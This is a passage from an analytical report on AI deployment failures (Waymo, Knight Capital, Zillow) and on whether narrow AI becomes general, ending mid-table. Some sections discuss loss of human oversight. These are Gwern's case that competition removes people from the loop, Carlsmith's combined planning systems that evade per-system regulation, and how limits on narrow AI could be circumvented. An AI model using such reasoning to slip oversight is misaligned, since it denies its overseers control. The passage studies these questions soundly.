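The fix did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips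 in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the company's second in the state that year.

Later in November, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day. One recall concerned closed lanes, and the other was issued because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The remedy so far for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

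None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so the crash comparison would not have counted them. It also covers only surface streets. Waymo's good record there is not evidence about freeways, where the company had driven too few miles for a separate comparison. Waymo's monitoring found the incidents, but the company twice judged a repair sufficient when it was not. The state, which could suspend permission without first proving what was wrong with the software, ended the risk on California's freeways.

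### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its trading software. The software followed rules written by people rather than rules learned from data. The case is still relevant to AI because it shows what happens when a fast system makes a mistake and nothing outside it limits the damage.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to one server and nobody checked. When orders reached that server, they set off an old function that Knight no longer used. That function was originally able to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that feature years earlier and never retested the remaining code.

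The server therefore kept buying and selling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the servers where it worked correctly, which made the problem worse.

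Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and according to the SEC, nobody acted on them that day. The Market Access Rule already required automatic limits. But Finance Magnates, citing the SEC's list of failings, reported that Knight had not connected the account accumulating the shares to its controls on the firm's total financial exposure. A working limit on that exposure could have stopped the trading early, whatever had caused it.

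### Zillow's house prices

The property company Zillow ran a service, Zillow Offers, that bought houses directly from their owners and resold them a few months later, relying partly on learned models to estimate what each house would sell for. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to get for them. It wrote down their value by $304 million, forecast a further loss of at least $240 million and closed the service. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved much less predictable than the company expected.

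A model like this can do well in validation and still lose the company money. Suppose it values a group of $400,000 houses, and half of its estimates are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so its average error is zero. But owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. A fair test would have to use the houses whose owners accepted, and the company learns those results only when it sells them.

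The models were not the only cause of the failure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had raised the models' offers in order to buy more houses. No regulator had to approve the models, and the failure showed up as a loss in the company's accounts.

### The failures compared by cause

| Cause | Cases | What missed it | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | Epic's first version; possibly Zillow | Tests on other hospitals' patients; tests on houses the company did not buy | External validation; resale losses |
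| Conditions outside the design | Uber; Waymo in floods and closed lanes; Zillow | Assessment of risks before use | Crash investigation; company monitoring; resale losses |
| Faulty change | Waymo and school buses; Knight Capital | Tests before release | Monitoring and police citations; trading losses |
| Weak human supervision | Uber; Knight Capital | Managers | Investigators, after the damage |
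| Late or incomplete reporting | Cruise | Regulators who relied on the company's account | Regulators who learned of the full video |

Most of the cases had more than one cause. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside crossings, but an attentive driver might have saved the woman the car hit. Knight's error began with a software change and grew because staff ignored emails and limits were missing.

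Approval before sale can help with the first two causes if the reviewer asks for evidence from the right patients or roads. It does little about faulty changes made after approval. The FDA's change control plan suits these best, because it makes a company set its tests before it knows the results. Even so, a similar plan for Waymo's August 2025 release would have helped only if its tests had included stopped school buses.

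The measures that limited harm most quickly did not require anyone to understand the fault. Waymo kept its cars away from possible floods on the day of the incident, and California closed its freeways to them within days of the last construction-zone entries. An exposure limit could have reduced the harm at Knight in the same way. Such restrictions are easiest to apply when a system's uses are already divided, for example into freeways and city streets, so that one can stop while the others continue.

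## Arguments and expert forecasts on whether narrow systems become general

Crash records and clinical trials show how existing systems perform, so they can't settle whether narrow systems will become general. Most writing on that question is argument, and writers often misunderstand each other because they have different routes from narrow to general systems in mind. Someone who doubts that engineers could extend a chess program into a general intelligence may still expect a general-purpose model to replace the chess program.

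### Whether a narrow success is a first step

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the belief that all work on AI lies on one continuum ending in human-like intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. In Mitchell's examples, admirers hailed Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM later described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and people called OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

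Dreyfus saw common sense as the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum. Mitchell agrees and cites the field's history. In the 1980s companies built expert systems by writing down specialists' rules. The programs failed in situations the rules did not cover, because the specialists also relied on knowledge they had never thought to write down. Neural networks have a related weakness, shortcut learning, in which a network finds a statistical pattern that gives correct answers for the wrong reason. A network that reads X-rays might learn to recognise images from the portable scanner that hospitals use for their sickest patients, and do well until it is used at a hospital that scans everyone with the portable machine.

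This is an argument against extension and, less strongly, against transfer. It remains convincing for most narrow systems. If a company raises a retinal screener's accuracy from 95% to 99%, the screener is no closer to reading a chest X-ray.

GPT-3 is the awkward example because, in hindsight, it was a step toward general-purpose AI. Nobody turned Deep Blue or Watson into a general-purpose system, but OpenAI and its competitors enlarged and refined the approach behind GPT-3, and the resulting models write software and prove new theorems. Mitchell warned in 2021 that researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure, so a high score in "reading comprehension" may reflect something much less impressive. The warning was fair then, but it is harder to apply to a working program or a computer-checked proof.

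However, GPT-3's training was broad from the start. Its developers trained it only to predict text, but they used an enormous variety of text. Its success counts against pessimism about general AI, but gives little support to the idea that a system trained on narrow data will become more general.

The monkey comparison also leaves out what people learn from building narrow systems. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning and graphics chips. Language models later depended on both. The winning network only ever classified images, so a narrow system can help researchers build more general ones without becoming general itself.

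### When broad training is cheaper

A company that wants a single narrow skill may still do best to start from a broad model, usually because it lacks examples of the skill. In Google's REMEDIS project, training on everyday photographs greatly reduced the number of labelled retinal images researchers needed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to more complex work in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that nobody has thousands of labelled examples of designing a good railway system or running a company well, so the practical way to automate such work may be to train a system generally and specialise it afterwards. In one study with number puzzles, networks learned a complex skill more easily when their training included the simpler skills it was built from, which gives this approach some experimental support.

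A simple calculation shows when breadth pays. Suppose a developer wants to cover *n* tasks. A specialist system built from scratch costs *c* for each task, whereas a broad model costs *B* once and then *f* to adapt to each task. The broad model is cheaper if

*B* + *nf* < *nc*, which means *n* > *B*/(*c* − *f*).

If the broad model costs $100 million, a specialist model $1 million and each adaptation of the broad model $100,000, the broad model is cheaper overall from the 112th task. A hospital that needs three tools would not train a broad model, but a supplier with thousands of customers would, and could then rent it to the hospital for less than the price of three specialist models.

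Running costs favor specialized models, since a large model uses more computing for every answer. In the same example, adapting the broad model saves $900,000 per task in development. If each of its answers costs a tenth of a cent more than a specialized model's, the extra running costs cancel that saving after 900 million answers. Few retinal screeners will ever process that many images, but a large email provider's spam filter might process that many emails within days.

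Carlsmith lists other considerations on both sides. The camera and torch in a phone are worse than the best separate ones, yet most people carry the phone. A factory with flexible robots doesn't have to replace them when it changes its product, and one assistant for email, scheduling and travel is easier to manage than three. A general-purpose model also accepts instructions in ordinary language, so a buyer can try it on a job that no existing product does.

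These arguments for transfer and replacement are limited because a company that trains a broad model doesn't have to sell a broad product. It can train a small network to copy the large model's answers on one task, a technique called distillation, and release only the small one. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to expect general-purpose models to exist, but a much weaker reason to expect clinics and banks to stop using narrow systems.

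### Why tools may become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition also pushes AI systems to act on their own. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, as a map application does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Gwern was responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, that even very advanced AI could remain a tool.

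Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If software speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* becomes, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each decision, *p* is 0.5, and even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person.

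People who work with AI may also stop contributing much. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, the players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to collect, or when to stop collecting, can learn more from the same effort than one given a fixed dataset. The essay includes a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

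The proof leaves out the cost of mistakes. A bank that lets software move money has to cover the losses when the software gets it wrong, so it may sensibly prefer a less capable tool. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue. Some control can also remain after the person is removed. The essay cites Knight Capital as a firm that traded too fast for human supervision, but an automatic exposure limit would have worked as fast as the trading.

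Agency is also different from generality. A trading program can act alone and still do only one thing. But extending a system to finish a whole job can make it more general, because it then needs every skill the job involves. For example, software that recommends flights only has to compare them, but if it books the whole trip, it must also handle payments, changed plans and a hotel that doesn't reply.

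Gwern was right that the industry would move toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense, since users want agents. But the companies mostly built those agents on models that were already general, so the shift is weak evidence that a narrow tool, such as a credit-scoring model, will grow into a general agent.

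### Combining many narrow services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler expects general abilities to come from combining many narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any single system that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals.

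Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover a region. Software could match requests to services by representing each as a list of numbers, or vector. It would compare the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If a request to translate a Portuguese contract scored 0.9 with a legal translation service and 0.1 with an image classifier, the software would send it to the translation service. If no service scored well, the software would send the request to a service that would train a new system for the task.

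Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in comprehensive services as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecast is therefore about how the parts of AI fit together, and it does not predict that AI will stay limited. Separate services are easier to test before use, and one service can check another's work. Drexler concludes that a single self-improving agent would add little of practical value.

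Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* raises three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have almost no past examples, and people handle them with common sense drawn from many fields. Agents may also be easier to train than services. And intelligence may depend on choosing what to pay attention to, which already involves a kind of agency. Drexler answers the first doubt by arguing that a system can have broad knowledge and still provide only a bounded service. For example, a translator benefits from knowing history, law and chemistry, but still only translates. The other two doubts are harder to dismiss now that companies train general-purpose models to act.

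One of Drexler's technical reasons for expecting separate AI services is weaker now than it was in 2019. He thought then that it would be surprising if a single network architecture were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating French. Developers have since used the transformer, an architecture invented for translation, for images, protein structures and board games as well. This doesn't rule out his plan, because two transformers trained on different data are still different systems.

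To illustrate a consequence for safety, Carlsmith describes four narrow systems that automate a chief executive's planning. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of the four has the goal of making the company money, but together they make and carry out plans to do so. A regulator who approved each system separately would not have assessed what they do together.

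The example also shows why most combinations stay narrow. Three hospital tools behind one menu gain no fourth ability, because none of them can take an unfamiliar job, divide it up and assign the pieces. Carlsmith's fourth system does part of that work. Today the obvious candidate for such a coordinator is a language model that can use other software. That combination would be general largely because it contains a general-purpose model, which differs from Drexler's picture of narrow parts adding up to a general system.

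### Many modules or one general method

Drexler's question had come up earlier in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008. Hanson expected powerful AI to need many components and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which many specialised companies would supply. Yudkowsky put more weight on general methods, and thought a single project might improve its AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event he called "foom".

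In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had made this Go program stronger than its earlier AlphaGo by removing specialised parts. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and it had trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network that learned only from games against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and training then adjusted the network towards the moves the search selected. The program reached a superhuman level after three days.

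Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a small team at one firm can often greatly improve one of its products. Innovations vary in size, so we should expect an occasional large one, but most value comes from many small ones. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so success at it is little evidence of how many tools a system would need for less clearly defined work.

Language models are a better test because their tasks are so varied. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeated the pattern, with a simple, standard architecture and a lot of computing power beating all sorts of more specialised algorithms, often without fine-tuning. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scorecard of the debate, lists among its easier cases Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as a vast set of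 logical facts. He was right, and language models picked up much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

So far, Hanson has been more accurate about the chance that one project would take over the whole field. Several companies have general-purpose models of similar strength, and they copy each other's methods. Yudkowsky has been more accurate about replacement, since general methods have displaced many specialised ones.

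### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reject generality as a goal. They consider human abilities much less general than they seem. Evolution made humans good at moving, seeing and planning because survival depended on it. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but cheap software plays far better, so in their view he is good at chess only by comparison with other humans.

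Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists wherever resources are limited. An animal suited to several environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them. In machine learning, training one network on several tasks can cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in opposite directions. DeepMind's AlphaFold made its breakthrough with a design and training aimed only at protein structure. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

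Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the obvious counterexample, the success of large general-purpose models, by noting that many of these models contain "experts", groups of weights that handle only some of the input. They see this as specialisation inside an apparently general system, though that depends partly on what counts as specialisation. When the French company Mistral examined the experts in its Mixtral model, it found no clear division by subject. However the experts divide the input, the developer also trains such a model as a whole and sells it as one product for many purposes, and a buyer choosing between it and a specialist model cares about the results and the price.

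They also want something broader than their title suggests. They call it Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. It would be extremely general under Roman Yampolskiy's test, which is whether a system can change fields without a redesign. Their position is best read as a forecast that a broad learner will produce specialised systems, which is close to Drexler's forecast. They argue against the idea that one model that does everything will replace specialised systems, but their argument leaves room for specialised systems to be combined.

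When LeCun made the case in public, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis objected that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and foundation models are approximately Turing machines and could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

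Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory. They write that humans can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. They are right that being able to compute anything in principle establishes little. A spreadsheet of unlimited size could do that too, and nobody calls spreadsheets intelligent. But their own comparison also establishes little, because nearly all the "possible problems" they count are ones nobody will ever have, as a closer look at the theorem they rely on shows.

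### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

In popular form, the No Free Lunch theorem is the claim that no algorithm is best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version concerns search, where an algorithm looks for a good solution by trying candidates. Let *X* be a finite set of candidates and *Y* a finite set of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a score. An algorithm tries *m* different candidates, choosing each in the light of the scores so far, and *d* is the sequence of scores it sees. Then, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

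Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f* from *X* to *Y*. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm, if all functions count equally. Careful search does no better on average than trying candidates at random.

Wolpert had earlier proved similar results for learning from examples, and a small case shows why they hold. Suppose a clinic records three yes-or-no symptoms, which gives eight possible combinations, and each combination has a yes-or-no diagnosis. A learning algorithm sees the correct diagnosis for six combinations and has to predict the other two, which could turn out four ways. Whatever it predicts, it will get both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy across them is 50%. An algorithm that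 copies the diagnosis of the most similar patient therefore does exactly as well on average as one that always chooses the opposite.

No doctor would believe that about real patients, because similar symptoms usually have similar causes. Some of the four possibilities are therefore much more likely than others, but the theorem's average gives them all equal weight.

Equal weighting matters a great deal in larger problems. Twenty black-or-white pixels can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different images, and there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to label those images "healthy" or "diseased". Almost all of these labellings are random noise, and even the shortest description of one is about as long as a list of its million answers. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be described even 100 bits more briefly than that list. Any rule that a person would recognise as a medical diagnosis belongs to that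 tiny fraction. An average that weights all labellings equally is therefore in effect an average over noise, on which no method can do well.

The theorem does support Goldfeder and colleagues' modest conclusion that an algorithm succeeds only when its assumptions fit the problem. But a broad assumption can fit many problems. Language, proteins and photographs all contain regular patterns, so an algorithm that favours such patterns can beat random guessing on all three. The theorem also doesn't show that specialised algorithms are better, because averaged over all possible problems they perform the same as any other algorithm.

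The no-free-lunch theorem does not refute even the widest definition of intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments, but they give simple environments more weight than complicated ones. With unequal weights, the average performance of different systems can differ. Goldfeder and colleagues can still object that no finite machine would do well in so many environments, but that objection rests on limited resources rather than on the theorem.

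The remaining argument for specialisation is about limited resources. Within a fixed budget, covering more tasks may leave less for each, or the tasks may help one another, as they do in transfer learning. Finding out which effect is larger for reading scans or assessing loans requires training the systems and comparing them, because the answer can't be derived mathematically.

### Proposals to keep AI narrow

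Some researchers expect general AI to be possible but think people should not build it. Yampolskiy argues that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, and perhaps nobody can, so developers should make narrow tools for particular problems such as curing a disease. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre is mainly concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful AI that lacks at least one of these and prevent systems that combine all three, partly by capping training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP.

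Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes limiting an AI's agency rather than its breadth, although people often group his proposal with these. His "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge of the world, form theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions with honest estimates of uncertainty, but it would have no goals and take no actions.

Whether such limits could last depends on which of the other arguments hold. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, narrow systems are also the best ones, and a society loses little by keeping to them. If Gwern is right, every company and government can gain by going a little further than its rivals, and voluntary restraint will fail. Even Drexler, who sees little practical use for AGI agents, thinks people will probably build them "unless actively prevented", because so many want to. The limits would then last only if they were enforced,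 both within countries and between them.

Medical regulators show that enforcement is possible, but they restrict what a company offers, so a company can comply while running its medical chatbot on a general-purpose model. Limits on the model itself, like Aguirre's cap or the ban proposed in the US Congress, are harder to maintain as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, after five years a fixed cap on computing would permit models as capable as those that now need about 180 times as much computing as the cap allows.

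Another difficulty is that people can combine narrow systems. Carlsmith's four planning systems could each pass a test of narrowness, so a rule would have to cover how people connect systems and who or what coordinates them. Bengio's Scientist AI has a similar weakness. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer automatically and report the result, which would turn an adviser into an agent. A developer who kept control of the model could block this, but probably not after releasing the weights.

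If broad training is the cheapest way to obtain many narrow skills, a strict limit on broad models would also make narrow tools worse or more expensive. The proposals could still work, but someone would have to keep enforcing them, because the economic arguments give little reason to expect AI to stay narrow by itself.

### What AI researchers expect

In surveys, researchers rarely ask experts whether narrow systems become general. They usually ask when AI will reach a certain level, without specifying how it gets there. In the newest large survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same experts repeatedly since 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to have an effect by 2040 comparable to a "technology of the century". Either a general system or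 a collection of narrow ones could have that effect.

A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The result is hard to interpret because "current approaches" could mean only larger language models or could include reinforcement learning, which companies have since expanded.

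Earlier surveys asked experts for dates. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the three most recent surveys below, inviting authors from leading AI conferences. For the oldest, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | What machines would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
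| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | The same | 2061 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a trend towards earlier forecast dates. The table shows this trend only from 2022 onwards, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The oldest survey gave the earliest date, though for an easier goal.

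The low response rates make the results uncertain. If half of the people who answered in 2023 held some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of the 85% who did not reply. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but people who find the subject exciting or alarming may well be more willing to answer.

Wording affects the forecasts even more. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for an even chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for every task and every occupation should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Carlsmith found similar inconsistencies in the 2016 results and advised against giving the exact numbers much weight.

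Individual forecasts also depend on definitions. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. A month earlier, The Decoder reported, his colleague Shane Legg had said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. These statements need not conflict, because Legg's definition is less demanding. Mitchell recalls that Legg predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Both men have firsthand knowledge of the technology, and both work for a company that benefits when investors and customers believe AGI is near.

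Experts have a poor record of predicting which research will lead to human-level AI. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds would contribute most, nearly half of the respondents chose cognitive science. It ranked ahead of neural networks and large datasets, the two options that today's general-purpose models depend on most.

Surveys like these are good evidence of how much informed people disagree, but they help little in judging who is right, because nobody has yet built up a record of correct predictions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may improve on this, since its members also forecast nearer events, and those forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. An expert who does well on questions about 2027 could still be wrong about 2040, but their record would be a reason to give their forecasts more weight than the others'.

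## Experiments on whether narrow training gives broad abilities

Researchers can test whether training on one task affects others by changing the training and measuring the result. The meaning of the result depends on the network they start with. An untrained network gets all its skills from the experiment. But if a little extra training on one subject changes how a language model handles another, the training may only have altered how the model uses abilities it had already learned from a large part of the internet.

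### A hard task that networks learned only alongside easier ones

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks from scratch on puzzles made of ones and zeros. Each network had to give the parity of certain digits, which is 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and 0 if it is even. Control digits at the start of each puzzle showed which subtask to do, and the network had to learn from examples what each control digit meant and which digits counted.

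For example, the nine digits might be 101100111, with the first control digit standing for positions 1, 4 and 7 and the second for positions 2, 5 and 9.

| Control digits switched on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 0 |

A network that can already do the two simple tasks has a shortcut to the combined one, because it only needs to compute the parity of their answers. When those answers are 1 and 1, the combined answer is 0.

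The main experiment used 64 digits and four simple tasks, each involving four of the digits. The hard task was to compute the parity of all 16 digits used in the simple tasks. When training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within that limit.

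The hard task is hard because partial progress doesn't lower the error rate. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits is still right only half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only about 635,000 to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in one layer and combined them in the next. In support of this, networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, even when the shallower networks had as many adjustable weights.

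Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and are unsure how strong the effect is in practice. They note that developers can often train a good specialist on data from its own field, and that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The easy tasks are also, by design, exact components of the hard one, so the result supports including a skill's components in its training. It gives no reason to think that unrelated material, such as poetry, would help a network read scans.

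It also concerns how broad training helps with a narrow skill, not how a narrow skill spreads to other tasks. That benefit is part of the economic case for general-purpose models.

### Robots that share training across tasks

Robotics offers a less artificial test of shared training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) trained networks to copy people who steered robot arms remotely. The shared training used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including the team's own recordings of more than 500 tasks. For comparison, the team trained a separate network from scratch for each test task. In the randomised real-world trials, the people running the robot did not know which network was controlling it.

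Networks that received the shared training and were then fine-tuned on a single task did better overall than the single-task networks. On tasks included in the shared training, the advantage was clearest when the team changed the conditions.

| Simulated tasks, out of 16 | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training clearly better | 3 | 10 |
| No clear difference | 12 | 5 |
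| Single-task training clearly better | 1 | 1 |

Under usual conditions, the fine-tuned network did worse on one task, turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in only about a third of attempts, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting position. Under changed conditions, it did worse on a different task, stacking plates, and the team found no single cause.

Without fine-tuning, the broadly trained network did not clearly beat the specialists in any of eight real-world comparisons, and it was clearly worse in three. The team later found an error in how it prepared the data for the shared training, which may have contributed to the poor results. The real-world trials could also detect only large differences. With 50 attempts each, two networks that succeed about half the time must differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

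On tasks outside the shared training, the fine-tuned networks needed fewer demonstrations than the specialists to reach the same performance. They were better at learning new tasks, but they still needed demonstrations of each one, and their breadth came from the hundreds of tasks the developers had chosen to include in the training.

Training one network on several tasks seems to work best when the tasks are closely related. *RoboAgent* (2023) compared networks on the steps of heating soup. A network trained on all four steps beat separate networks on most of them, and it also beat a network trained on every kitchen activity in the study. In driving, *RMT-PPAD* (2025) points to losses in YOLOP, an earlier network that detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines at the same time. YOLOP performed worse on every measure except one when trained on the three tasks together than when trained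 on each alone. A carmaker might still accept the loss, because one shared network runs faster than three separate ones.

### Cutting a broad network down to a narrow one

A developer that has to train broadly to get a narrow skill might hope to remove the other skills afterwards. That would also help people who want to keep AI narrow for safety reasons. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that mattered least.

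The first experiments used pruning to keep one skill and remove another in networks that had learned two unrelated groups of parity puzzles. Pruning for one group would have erased the other if each had its own neurons, but in many networks some neurons mattered for both. Even when a network was pruned as heavily as possible without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often restored part of the unwanted one. The amount of overlap varied between networks, although they differed only in size and random starting weights.

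A different method worked better on these small networks. Michaud and colleagues trained each network further on the wanted puzzles, with a penalty that added up the size of each neuron's weights:

penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron),

where the sum runs over all neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the square root is taken neuron by neuron, the cheapest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink whole neurons to nothing, rather than to make every weight slightly smaller. After this training they could prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not come back with retraining.

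The researchers then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, to predict only Python code. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning followed by retraining gave better Python predictions than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons.

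In the language model experiment, Michaud and colleagues measured how well the pruned model predicted Python, but not whether it had lost its other abilities. This gap is important for safety because a smaller model that is good at Python might still know some chemistry. They also admit that their pruning method is simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

Whether a general-purpose model's abilities can be separated matters for every proposal to make a narrow version of one. If the model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. If its abilities all depend on one general method, a narrow version that is equally good at its job may have to contain most of the original.

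### Training a language model only on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model already pre-trained on broad data. They trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

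To measure the effect on other subjects, they defined a transferability index. For each group of tests, they calculated the average relative gain:

Δ*R* = average of (new score − old score) / old score.

The index for a group is its gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × Δ*R*(group) / Δ*R*(mathematics).

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its law score rises from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the index for law is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other subject as it got better at mathematics.

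The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Other reasoning" includes science, programming, planning and medical questions. "Everyday language" includes answering questions in conversation, following instructions and recognising made-up facts.

| Tests | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
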